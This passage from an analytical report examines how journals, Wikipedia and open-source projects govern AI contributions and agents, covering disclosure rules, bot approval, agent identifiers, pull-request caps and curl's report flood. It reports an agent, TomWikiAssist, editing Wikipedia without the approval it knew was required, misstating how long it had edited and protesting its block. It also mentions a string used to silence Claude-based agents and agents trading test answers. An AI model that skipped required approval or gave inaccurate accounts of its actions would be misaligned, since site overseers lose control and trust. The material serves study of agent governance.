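*Science* reached a similar position after first trying a ban. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, editor-in-chief Holden Thorp announced in the editorial *ChatGPT Is Fun, but Not an Author* that the Science journals would not accept text or images produced by AI tools and would treat their use as scientific misconduct. In November 2023 the journals began to allow AI-assisted writing if authors disclosed it, supplied their prompts and took responsibility for accuracy. AI-generated images still needed an editor's permission. *Nature*'s editors had never barred AI text, and in their ground rules of January 2023 they asked researchers to document in the paper any use of language models.

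In 2023, arXiv and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) both refused to credit AI systems as authors. arXiv is a server where researchers post papers before peer review, and many medical journals follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Under the ICMJE's criteria, an author must contribute to the work, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. An AI model may contribute a great deal, but it cannot answer a letter from a reader who has found an error, or lose a job for inventing data. For much the same reason, the Linux kernel's developers do not accept a sign-off from an AI.

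ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, applies the principle to reviewers as well as authors. Under its 2026 rules, anyone who uses a language model must disclose it and is responsible for what the model produces. The organisers reject papers with extensive undisclosed use without a full review. They treat invented references as a breach of the conference's code of ethics by the authors, and a reviewer who posts false claims or invented references can have their own submitted papers rejected. The penalty for reviewers works because they are often also authors and so have something to lose, while a stranger sending a patch to Dana rarely does.

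The organisers use AI-detection software only to choose which papers to examine. Because the software makes mistakes, they act only when a senior researcher overseeing the reviews finds concrete evidence. An invented reference is good evidence because anybody can check whether the cited paper exists, and the author is at fault whether they or a model invented the reference. Showing that an author concealed AI use is harder, since it depends on knowing how they wrote the paper.

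Agents4Science, an online conference organised from Stanford University in October 2025, tested what AI systems could contribute to research. It required an AI system to be the lead author of each paper and used language models as its first reviewers. It drew more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Human experts helped to judge the leading papers, and each paper still had human co-authors who could answer for it.

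### Vague thresholds

A disclosure rule has to specify how much AI use requires disclosure. Hora and Robbes found that many policies rely on words such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful", which honest contributors could interpret differently. Some projects avoid the problem by requiring disclosure of all AI use or by not requiring any.

| Project | What it makes | When contributors should disclose AI use |
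|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit | Toolkit for building software from specifications | After "any kind of AI assistance" |
| LLVM | Compiler | When work contains "substantial amounts" of generated content |
| Docusaurus | Website generator | When AI generated "a significant portion" of the code |
| Oh My Zsh | Add-ons for a command-line shell | When they used AI tools "meaningfully" |
| Linux kernel | Operating system core | When a tool created "a meaningful amount of content" |
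| ClickHouse | Database | Never |

Graphite's *AI contribution policy* sets a line limit instead. Contributors to this graphics editor may use a chatbot, but not an agent, for snippets of fewer than 40 lines that they copy by hand. The limit is easy to understand, but a contributor could get around it by pasting 200 lines as six snippets. It is also a poor measure of risk, since ten lines that check passwords matter more than 100 lines of routine tests.

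The kernel's guidelines use examples to clarify the disclosure rule. It covers a new function from a chatbot and an AI-written changelog, but not spelling corrections or automatic renaming, and anyone in doubt should disclose. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a developer who replied to Corbet's proposal, suggested recording the task, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would be more useful to a reviewer than a judgement of how much AI was used, because a patch whose tests came from a model needs different checking from one whose design did.

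Defenders can also accept some vagueness about what counts as substantial AI use, because contributors must understand their work either way. A contributor who wrongly decides that their AI use was insubstantial still has to explain the code when a maintainer asks.

### The cost of being honest

In a July exchange on the kernel mailing list, quoted in a reply by Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), the maintainer Vlastimil Babka argued that nobody can enforce the AI disclosure tag, because a contributor can always deny using AI and no definite proof exists. As a result, he said, maintainers treat people who disclose worse than people who lie. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, answered that kernel development depends on trust, and that maintainers will hold anyone they catch deceiving them to a higher standard.

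Whether a contributor gains by concealing AI use depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a contributor expects disclosure to delay a patch by two weeks, and discovery of concealed AI use to bring six months of extra scrutiny. A purely selfish contributor would conceal it if the chance of being caught was below about one in 13. Pinchart hoped that most people who know the rule would follow it anyway, but admitted that this might be naive.

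Some projects try to remove the penalty. Deno's developers, who make software that runs JavaScript programs, promise "no penalty" for using AI tools, and the developers of Electron, a framework for desktop programs, say they don't use disclosure to police tools. But a promise to ignore the label would leave little reason to ask for it. In a reply to Layton's proposal, one kernel developer wrote that the information helps in deciding how to review and prioritize a patch, and another agreed. So disclosure is useful largely because it lets reviewers treat the patch differently, and some contributors will hide AI use to avoid that treatment. Projects can reduce the problem by responding in ways that help a good patch, such as asking for more tests, instead of moving every labelled patch to the back of the queue.

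### When the signature is a formality

The most serious weakness is that a signature doesn't show anybody read the work. An operator can tell an agent to submit patches in the operator's name, and the "Promptsplainers" whom de Icaza describes can answer a reviewer's questions by pasting them into a chatbot. As models improve, more of those answers will be correct, so Dana's question about the year 1900 will catch fewer people. A video call with the contributor would be a better test, but hardly any volunteers have time for that.

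Defenders reply that sign-offs never proved care, since careless people signed bad patches long before language models, and that signatures were useful mainly because the project knew whom to ask when something went wrong. In October 2026, for example, Torvalds submitted patches, written with Anthropic's Claude Code, to relieve a bottleneck that arises when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot's summary of press coverage, he ran the benchmarks himself and reported a 23-fold gain in a synthetic test. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. An expert's name on the patches had not prevented the error, but the reviewers could raise it with him, and he passed the work to another developer who knew the problem.

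This reply works best for people with a reputation to protect, such as Torvalds, who has built his over decades, or an ICLR author with a career at stake. The owner of a new GitHub account can abandon it after one bad patch and open another. Faced with overwhelming evidence of AI slop from one contributor, Stoakes told them they would have to rebuild trust, but other developers disagreed, and a long, draining argument followed. Stoakes wants maintainers to have clear permission to dismiss such work quickly, and expects that newcomers to the kernel will eventually start with no trust and have to earn it.

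## The case for admitting identified agents step by step

Supporters of graded access want agents to earn trust, as Stoakes expects newcomers to the kernel to do. The operator declares the agent and accepts responsibility for it, and the institution can withdraw the agent's permissions at any time.

Dana, who maintains a calendar library, could let an agent that identifies itself report failing tests for a month, then open one pull request at a time, and later three. If its first ten fixes were sound, she could check the next one less closely. If it broke the leap-year calculations, she could remove its access and write to its operator. Under a ban she would get none of the sound fixes, and requiring a person to review every patch would use up much of the time an agent saves.

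Graded access also gives operators a reason to declare their agents, because maintainers offer declared agents some access. Under a ban, operators have a reason to disguise them.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with bots since 2002, when one called rambot began turning US census data into short articles about towns and counties. Under the English edition's bot policy as of May 2024, an operator first creates a separate account whose name shows it is automated, and identifies their own account on the bot's user page. They then file a public request stating precisely what the bot will do. Operators should already be editors in good standing, with experience of the kind of work they want to automate.

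Members of the Bot Approvals Group, technically experienced volunteers appointed by the community, question the operator and usually allow a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and fixes any mistakes. If the group approves the task, an editor who can assign user rights gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, so approved bots get less scrutiny as well as more speed. The customary limit is 20 edits a minute, or up to 28,800 a day, unless the bot has explicit approval to exceed it.

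Approval covers a task, so an operator who wants the bot to do something new usually has to apply again. Riskier tasks also have stricter requirements.

| What the bot would do | What its operator needs |
|---|---|
| Edit the operator's own user pages, or make a few edits on test pages | No approval |
| Make one kind of routine change across many articles | Approval for that task, usually after a trial |
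| Create pages on a large scale (more than about 25 to 50) | Approval, preferably after wider discussion |
| Correct spelling, or make other changes that depend on context | Proof that it will make no false corrections, or the community's consent to run it unsupervised |
| Use an administrator's powers | Administrator status, and community approval of the task before the technical review |

Operators must answer complaints promptly and repair any damage, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval. The policy also recommends a control that lets other editors stop a bot without blocking it, such as a page whose contents the bot checks before it acts. Operators of bots with administrators' powers must shut them down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. Headbomb, an editor quoted in the policy, compares approval to a driving licence, since people can get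 into trouble for driving without one even if they drive well, and can lose a licence they already have.

English Wikipedia has had about 300 flagged bot accounts in recent years. One of the best known, ClueBot NG, learned to recognise vandalism from past examples. By one estimate, bots were removing about half of all vandalism by 2015. Some of the largest bot projects ran on smaller editions, which set their own rules. Lsjbot, run by one Swedish operator, had created 2.7 million articles by 2014 and wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano and Waray editions. Approving a single bot can change a small edition more than all its human editors do.

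The procedure suits scripts better than it suits agents. A script that has repaired 50 broken links correctly will treat the next one the same way, so a trial is good evidence of how it will behave. An agent may choose a different kind of page each day, and its behaviour can change when its operator switches models. Almost everything an agent writes also depends on context, and the policy doesn't normally let bots correct even spelling without supervision. An operator could plausibly get approval for an agent that only repairs links, but an agent that picks its own subjects and writes articles would have had little chance even before Wikipedia's March 2026 ban on AI-written text.

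### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The agent behind it says in *The Interrogation* (Tom, 2026) that it wrote the articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. *TomWikiAssist*, a detailed report on the case in the newsletter The Wikipedian, describes the Long Bets article as competent enough to pass a casual review. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and an editor called SecretSpectre left a standard warning.

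The agent replied that it was an AI built on Anthropic's Claude, and added a notice to its user page. In *Being Flagged* (Tom, 2026), it wrote that it should have disclosed this at the start. It also wrote that it checked its citations against databases, and that SecretSpectre had recognised a pattern without looking at the citations. Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, which did not require showing that the articles were wrong.

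One editor tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude models. According to The Wikipedian, the agent fell silent. A few days later, Lebleu asked on the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit, whether the operator had told the agent to edit Wikipedia. The agent named its operator and said that the operator had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles itself. The operator had not reviewed its edits before they went live.

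An editor posted the string again, without effect, and then found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the software in between. The agent responded with a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of using a slur against it. An administrator then stopped it from editing its talk page as well. The string worked only until the operator's software changed, but the operator could not undo the block, which was on Wikipedia's own servers.

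The agent argued its case on its blog and on Moltbook, the social network for agents. In *The Interrogation* it called the block "Fair" but objected to the editors' questions about its identity and to the string. The next day, in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (Tom, 2026), it wrote that it had known a bot account needed approval, but had used an ordinary account on the theory that the rule didn't apply there. It said it had settled on this reading because approval was slow.

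The policy has no such gap. It covers automated editing from any account, and Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* advises against running an unapproved bot from one's own account. The agent's explanation may not be the real reason for its behaviour, since a language model can produce a plausible reason afterwards. The agent also wrote that it had been editing for weeks, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the week it was flagged.

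The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that Jacobs asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting and stopped watching closely after the first few edits. Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could add, though he found some of its articles odd. In Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he calls the editors' response an "overreaction" and admits that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The agent's protest is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done unprompted.

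Jacobs told Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) that he was surprised at how upset some people were. According to the agent, he would not have stopped it from skipping approval, because he thinks Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits. Rathbun made the same argument to Matplotlib's maintainers. Wikipedia's editors can answer it with Headbomb's licence argument. They ask for approval in advance because checking every edit by an unknown machine would use up the time approval is meant to save.

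Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* quotes Lebleu: "We got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open". According to ForkLog, which draws on 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, Lebleu added that other agents have an interest in hiding because revealing themselves would get them banned. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been editing through residential proxies (other people's home internet connections, which conceal where traffic comes from). It ignored their warnings and never said what it was.

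### Why an operator would register

The case shows a weakness in Wikipedia's incentives. A flag mainly gives a bot more speed and less scrutiny. That helps someone repairing 50,000 links, which nobody could do unnoticed from an ordinary account, but an agent that writes one article a day doesn't need extra speed or reduced scrutiny. Its operator would gain nothing from the flag, and applying would mean a trial and probably a refusal. The Wikipedian reports that some editors raised this problem in a discussion that began in February, pointing out that an agent can do harm without editing quickly.

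Supporters of graded access can reply that a site should then offer declared agents useful permissions. Wikipedia could let them suggest corrections on talk pages, where a person decides whether to use them. They could also alert editors to niche news, an idea from Jimmy Wales. Operators who mainly want an error fixed would have less reason to hide their agents, but those who want to publish unsupervised would still be better off hiding them unless the site gave them full access.

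Registration can also require less than Wikipedia's editors asked of Tom. One editor wanted the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and the agent's disclosure of a real name raised a problem under Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing users' identities. The bot policy requires only the operator's Wikipedia account. Wikipedia can hold a pseudonymous editor with years of contributions responsible because that editor has a reputation there to lose.

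### Signatures, paid access and labels

Websites have usually recognised bots by the name a program sends with each request, which any other program can copy, or by network address, which can change. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google helped draft in 2025, adds a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the published key. The signature covers the site's address and an expiry time, so a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires.

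The method builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops such standards, formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025, and OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent the same year. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, uses similar signatures so that shops can recognise agents buying for customers.

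A signature shows who controls the key, which would help the bank executive who told Mills that the bank struggled to tell one agent from another. But it doesn't show that the agent is well behaved, or that a customer asked for a particular transfer. For a similar problem, Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot that makes an edit at someone's request to identify that person publicly. The bot's operator must also verify that person's identity by a method that is hard to fake. A bank could likewise require the customer to confirm each payment above a certain amount.

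Some companies also keep lists of agents they recognise. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a category of "signed agents" for agents that individual users direct. This is separate from its older list of verified bots, such as search engine crawlers. A site owner can admit the signed agents and challenge unknown ones.

Paid access is another way to admit machines under set conditions. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI*, the Wikimedia Foundation launched its Enterprise interface because constant requests from crawlers were straining its servers. Large commercial users pay to receive data that is already public in a form that is easier to reuse. Crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file, but a paying customer that breaks its contract risks losing the service. Wikimedia Enterprise only lets machines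 read, however, so it offers little to agents that edit.

Forums and chat services often use labels. The chat platform Discord marks registered bots as apps, and the people who run each server choose whether a bot may read messages, post or remove members. They can expel it at any time, and Discord verifies a bot's developer before it can join more than 100 servers. This is close to the full form of graded access, and it works largely because bots need an administrator's invitation. X, formerly Twitter, has let operators label automated accounts since 2022, with a link to the account of the person in charge, but the label does little about operators who pose as people.

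### Identifiers for agents and proof of personhood

A signed request identifies an operator's key, but one company may run millions of agents. Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for individual instances of a system. An operator could attach details to each identifier, such as the instance's model and incident record. Dana could then ban one badly instructed agent without banning every customer of the same company. Identifiers would also help after an incident. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents that used an abandoned German wiki to trade test answers, and says only that they were "believed to be OpenAI's". An identifier could have shown whose they were, but agents trying to avoid monitoring might well have left it out.

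*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for people rather than agents, which lets someone prove they are a person without revealing which person. A government or another trusted issuer checks, for example by passport, that the applicant is real and has not already received one. When a forum asks, the person's phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, along with a pseudonym unique to that forum. A second account made with the same credential would produce the same pseudonym, so the forum can limit each person to one account. Other forums would see different pseudonyms, and the issuer would not learn where the person used the credential.

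The two proposals complement each other, since identifiers let honest operators declare their agents and personhood credentials let people show that they are not undeclared agents. A site that accepted both could be more cautious with accounts that had neither, and would not need to judge whether a post reads like a machine's. However, a person can hand their credential to an agent. Adler and colleagues see a use for this, because the agent could then show that it acts for a real person. A site that wanted only human conversation would still need to forbid the practice and have some way to detect it.

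### One operator, many identities

Graded access depends on agents' records, which are of little use if an operator can discard a bad one. If a project allows each new agent one pull request a week, an operator with 500 accounts can send 500 a week. If maintainers close 50 accounts, the operator can open 50 more. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many parties, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources.

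A limit of one credential per person would hold the operator of those 500 accounts to one pull request a week. The operator could still buy or rent other people's credentials. At 20 dollars each, 500 would cost 10,000 dollars. That would deter someone who pays 80 dollars to send fixes to 200 libraries, but not a serious criminal. Charging a deposit for each agent would have a similar effect without involving anyone's identity, though it would burden hobbyists most.

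An operator can also build a good record in order to misuse it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became a maintainer before adding a back door, which a developer discovered in March 2024. An operator with many agents could build such records in parallel with little effort. Good records are therefore better at screening out careless agents than patient attackers. Supporters of graded access can answer by tying permissions to the kind of action as well as to the record, as Wikipedia's editors do. Under this approach, 10,000 sound link repairs would justify letting an agent repair more links but not letting it control releases.

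### Who runs the gate

Approving an agent takes volunteers' time, and whether that time is well spent depends on how often the agent repeats the same work. If reviewing a bot takes ten hours and the bot then makes 50,000 edits, the review works out to less than a second per edit. If an agent wants to submit a single patch, the maintainer would do better to read the patch than to assess the agent. Graded access therefore suits large platforms and repetitive jobs, and a small project would have to rely on somebody else's assessment of the agent.

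Some communities have too few people to do any assessment. The Greenlandic Wikipedia took in so many faulty AI-assisted translations that its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, who was not a native speaker, asked the wider community to reconsider the project. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, the site has since shut down. An approval process there would have needed reviewers who could read Greenlandic, and a shortage of them was already part of the problem.

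If small projects rely on outside assessments, the assessors gain power. An agent that Cloudflare leaves off its list may meet obstacles on many sites, and a new company's agent is more likely to be left off than OpenAI's. A government that issues personhood credentials could refuse them to dissidents or refugees. Agents can avoid part of this problem because they can be identified without a central list. Any site can check a Web Bot Auth signature against the key on the operator's website, then decide for itself whether to admit the agent.

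Personhood credentials are harder to decentralise because somebody has to make sure that each person gets only one. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part. If the issuers don't compare records, a person could get a credential from each. But with five issuers, an operator with 500 accounts would be limited to five, so a site could tolerate some duplication to spread the power to refuse people.

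## The case for limiting every sender, human or machine

Some maintainers see no need to establish whether a person or an agent sent a patch. Nobody can reliably tell the difference, so they base their limits on things they can check: how much somebody sends, what the same account has sent before, and whether the work passes its tests.

AI use is also becoming too common to separate good work from bad. More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI. Most were accurate, but a ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded every one.

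Limits on every sender are meant to make mass submissions expensive, and some do this much better than others. The stranger in Dana's case spent 80 dollars sending one fix to each of 200 libraries, and one fix in ten was sound. The table shows how much several measures would add to that cost, and how much they would add if the stranger sent all 200 fixes to Dana.

| Measure | 200 fixes to 200 projects | 200 fixes to Dana |
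|---|---|---|
| Two open pull requests per account | Nothing | 100 accounts, or a wait while Dana deals with earlier fixes |
| Accounts must be 30 days old | A month's wait | A month's wait |
| Maintainer approves the idea first | 200 approved proposals | 200 approved proposals |
| A trusted member vouches for the sender | A sponsor in every project | One sponsor |
| Five-dollar deposit, returned if the fix is sound | 900 dollars | 900 dollars |
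| Computing puzzle before each submission | About seven seconds of computing | About seven seconds of computing |

### Caps on open pull requests

GitHub introduced caps on open pull requests on 17 June 2026. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a project can set how many an outsider may have open at once. An outsider who reaches the limit has to close one, or get one merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, so an operator can't have more open by running ten agents from one account.

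A cap on open pull requests limits how many one account can have waiting at a time, but sets no yearly total. If Dana allows each account two open pull requests and takes a week to answer each, one person can send her about 100 a year, or about 35 if she takes three weeks. A cap of two would have stopped 18 of the 20 pull requests that one person sent Kyverno's maintainers in 15 minutes.

There is little evidence yet on how much caps help. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* came out on 18 June, a day after the launch, and despite its title it has no before-and-after figures. It relies on comments from three maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, says the limits have made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, and Vincent Koc of OpenClaw welcome the feature without describing a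 result. GitHub reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026. Those are accepted changes, so the figures show that maintainers have more work, but not how much of it is slop or whether caps reduce the slop.

GitHub also admits that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of others. Dana's stranger does this, sending only one to each library. GitHub can see the pattern even though individual maintainers can't, and in June it was exploring limits that would apply across projects.

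The curl project lowered its cap to two in October. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg describes a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests and suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents produced. He would rather they get each change right before sending more. The cap applies "whether they use AI or not", so he doesn't have to prove his suspicion about any of them.

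### Asking for a record or an introduction

Since 28 October, GitHub has let projects automatically exempt people from the cap if their accounts are old enough or if the project has merged enough of their work (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). Account age is the weaker test, because an operator can open 500 accounts today and wait. Merged work is harder to fake in bulk, since a maintainer has to accept each change.

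Other projects ask people to discuss an idea before sending code. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* gives the terminal program Ghostty as an example. An agent can write a proposal as easily as a patch, so this adds little work for the sender, but it saves the maintainer time. Dana can reject a three-sentence proposal in a minute, while checking the finished patch would take her half an hour. Some developers have asked GitHub to enforce this by letting only people assigned to a reported problem open a pull request. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026), the company said it could explore the idea.

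Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, went further in February 2026 with Vouch, a tool that, by his description as quoted by Willison, blocks contributions from anyone a trusted person has not vouched for. Vouch keeps its list in a text file with one account name per line. A minus sign before a name denounces that person, which in effect blocks them, and a note can give the reason. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can also combine their lists, so a contributor trusted in one project could start work in another.

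Vouching is much harder to evade than denouncing. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports from a talk by Stenberg that banning reporters did little, because they could open a new account the next day, and that publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but not enough. A new account doesn't defeat vouching because it starts without a sponsor, but so does an honest newcomer who knows nobody in the project. Sharing denouncements carries a different risk, since one maintainer's mistaken denouncement could count against a person in projects where nobody has checked it.

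### Tests, deposits and puzzles

Automatic tests let a project reject bad code before a person looks at it. According to Chiang, no one at curl reviews a pull request until it passes all 200 automatic jobs. This may be why pull requests gave curl so little trouble at first. But an agent can run many of the same tests and keep revising until they pass, so passing doesn't show that a person took care. Tests also can't show whether the project wants the change, and they do little for vulnerability reports, which make claims in prose that somebody has to investigate.

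A deposit would make senders pay for false claims. When Stenberg planned curl's response to bad reports in August 2025, he listed a contract or deposit as a last resort, after changing platforms and ending rewards. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the flaw was real. A sender would break even if half of their reports were sound, while someone with one sound report in 20 would pay $200 and get $20 back. Nobody would have to judge whether a sender used AI, but the charge could discourage a student who has found something odd and isn't sure what it means.

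Some websites require a visitor's browser to do some computation before they let it in. Xe Iaso released one program for this, Anubis, in 2025 to protect sites from crawlers. The browser combines a text from the site with one number after another and runs each combination through a hash function until a result begins with enough zeros. Finding a result that begins with four zeros in base 16 takes about 65,000 guesses on average, but the site can check the answer with a single calculation.

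However, a processor that makes two million guesses a second solves such a puzzle in about a thirtieth of a second. It would solve a million puzzles in about nine hours, and renting it for that long costs less than a dollar. A person with an old phone, though, might wait several seconds for a single page. Puzzles can stop crude crawlers that don't run the code, but they hardly affect an operator who already pays forty cents to produce each patch.

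### How curl changed its incentives

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. Rewards ranged from 500 dollars for a minor flaw to 10,000 for a critical one, and over the life of the programme the project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than 100,000 dollars. AI made false reports nearly free to produce. If a report costs forty cents, the sender profits even when only one in 1,000 wins the smallest reward, while the maintainers spend hours checking the reports. In May 2025 one reporter described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. Stenberg estimated that the share of genuine reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

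Stenberg first tried making reporters declare any AI use, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, although he had predicted that this would not change much.

At first the change seemed to work. The project received only eight reports in February, one of them genuine (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*). But it had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub, and some senders may not have known where to go. The project soon returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and new reports arrived at once. By April they were coming at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15 to 16%, up from below 5% in 2025. That meant curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of genuine vulnerabilities as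 in 2025.

Ending the rewards probably removed some people who were gambling on a payout, but it can't explain why the remaining reports became so much better. Better models are a more likely cause. In an informal poll Stenberg ran, maintainers of more than 20 other projects said they were seeing the same change. The earlier flood also had causes besides money, since someone at his talk in February described a 600% increase in security reports to a project that had never paid for any.

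By spring, curl was receiving too many good reports, and a quality test can't reduce their number. The maintainers closed vulnerability reporting to everybody for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalls that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing other work. The project did not have to issue any emergency notices, and its paying customers were unaffected. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. He did not expect any serious attack resulting from the pause to come to light, but he was writing on the day it ended, too early to know.

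In October, with about ten new reports arriving a day, the curl project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that each report still takes as much work, but more people can share it. However, attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before a fix is released.

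### Projects closed to outsiders

The strictest limit is to refuse all outside pull requests. Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing tool tldraw, wrote a script to close them. According to LeadDev, the submitted code looked good on the surface, but contributors had clearly asked AI tools to fix the problem. GitHub has offered a setting with much the same effect since February 2026, and it extended the option to issues, the threads where people report problems or ask for features (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). PocketBase banned outside pull requests only temporarily.

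Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it concerns a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). Outsiders can therefore still contribute ideas. This policy makes sense if code has become cheap. If an outsider sends Dana a fix that cost forty cents, she saves forty cents and still has to check it. Learning that a certain date comes out wrong may be worth much more to her, and she can have her own agent write the fix.

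Several projects now work this way. AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June. Vercel's engineers set up agents that each do one job, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix. Four weeks later, Vercel reported that its agents wrote 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70 to 80% of issues. These are the company's own figures, and an agent can close an issue without solving the problem. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, argues that a team learns to trust an agent by seeing how the same instructions perform over time. The maintainers of Astro, a web framework, also ask the person who reported a bug to test the agent's fix before anyone on the team looks at it.

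These maintainers settled who is accountable for the agents by running them themselves. A volunteer like Dana might struggle to do the same, because setting up and supervising agents takes time, and she would still have to decide whether their fixes were right.

### What limits on everyone miss

A cap treats careless and energetic senders alike. Someone who has found ten real bugs in Dana's library has to wait while Dana reviews the patches two at a time, yet the cap doesn't stop a person from sending a single worthless patch. Defenders answer that good contributors get their work merged and soon earn an exemption, so the limit mostly affects people the project doesn't know yet. Curl's experience gives this some support. In *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, Stenberg reports that curl merged code from more authors, and more first-time authors, in 2026 than in any earlier year, and that the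 recent wave of pull requests continued after the cap fell to two, so most newcomers probably never reach the limit.

A more serious objection is that a good record can be misused. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in the XZ Utils attack and in the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages, came from accounts that developers already trusted. Limits on strangers would not have stopped either attack. Chiang concludes that such limits reduce volume but do not solve the problem of trust, and that projects are mistaken if they treat the limits as a security measure.

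Defenders of sender limits can accept exemptions for some accounts, because an exemption only lets the owner send more proposals, and somebody still has to review each one before it goes in. Permission to merge code or publish releases needs separate protection, as it does under graded access.

Closing pull requests also excludes more people than a ban on agents does. Someone who writes every line by hand can still contribute to matplotlib, which bars agents, but can't send a patch to tldraw. Maintainers who close pull requests reply that they accuse nobody and never have to guess who used AI. They can also point out that people can still suggest changes, as on Flue, or can usually copy the code and maintain their own version. That reply is weaker when a project also closes its issues. Chiang regards issues as the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. Without them,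 a user who notices a wrong date in Dana's library would have no obvious place to tell her.

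## Do agents and their users follow the rules, and can breaches be found?

A cap on open pull requests works whether or not the sender has read it, because GitHub enforces it automatically. Bans, disclosure rules and sign-offs depend much more on how senders behave. An agent may never read the rule, or may read it and ignore it, and in both cases the institution may be unable to tell. These failures need different remedies, because making a rule more prominent helps only if agents obey what they read, and a severe penalty deters few people if nobody can detect the breach.

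### A test of coding agents

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Yang, He and Zhou's *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (July 2026). They collected 455 written rules on AI from 102 open-source communities and sorted them into four types: bans on AI contributions, disclosure requirements, checks that contributors must run before submitting, and steps, such as opening the pull request, that a person must do. They then searched about 16,200 recently closed issues for simple, self-contained bugs in projects whose rule was in force before the fix. They used 106 of these issues, from 49 repositories, as a test called RepoComplianceBench.

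In each run an agent received one issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, including its rules. It had to deliver a patch and a pull request description. The researchers removed all later history from the copy so that the agent couldn't look up the answer. They tested four agents: OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex and then GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

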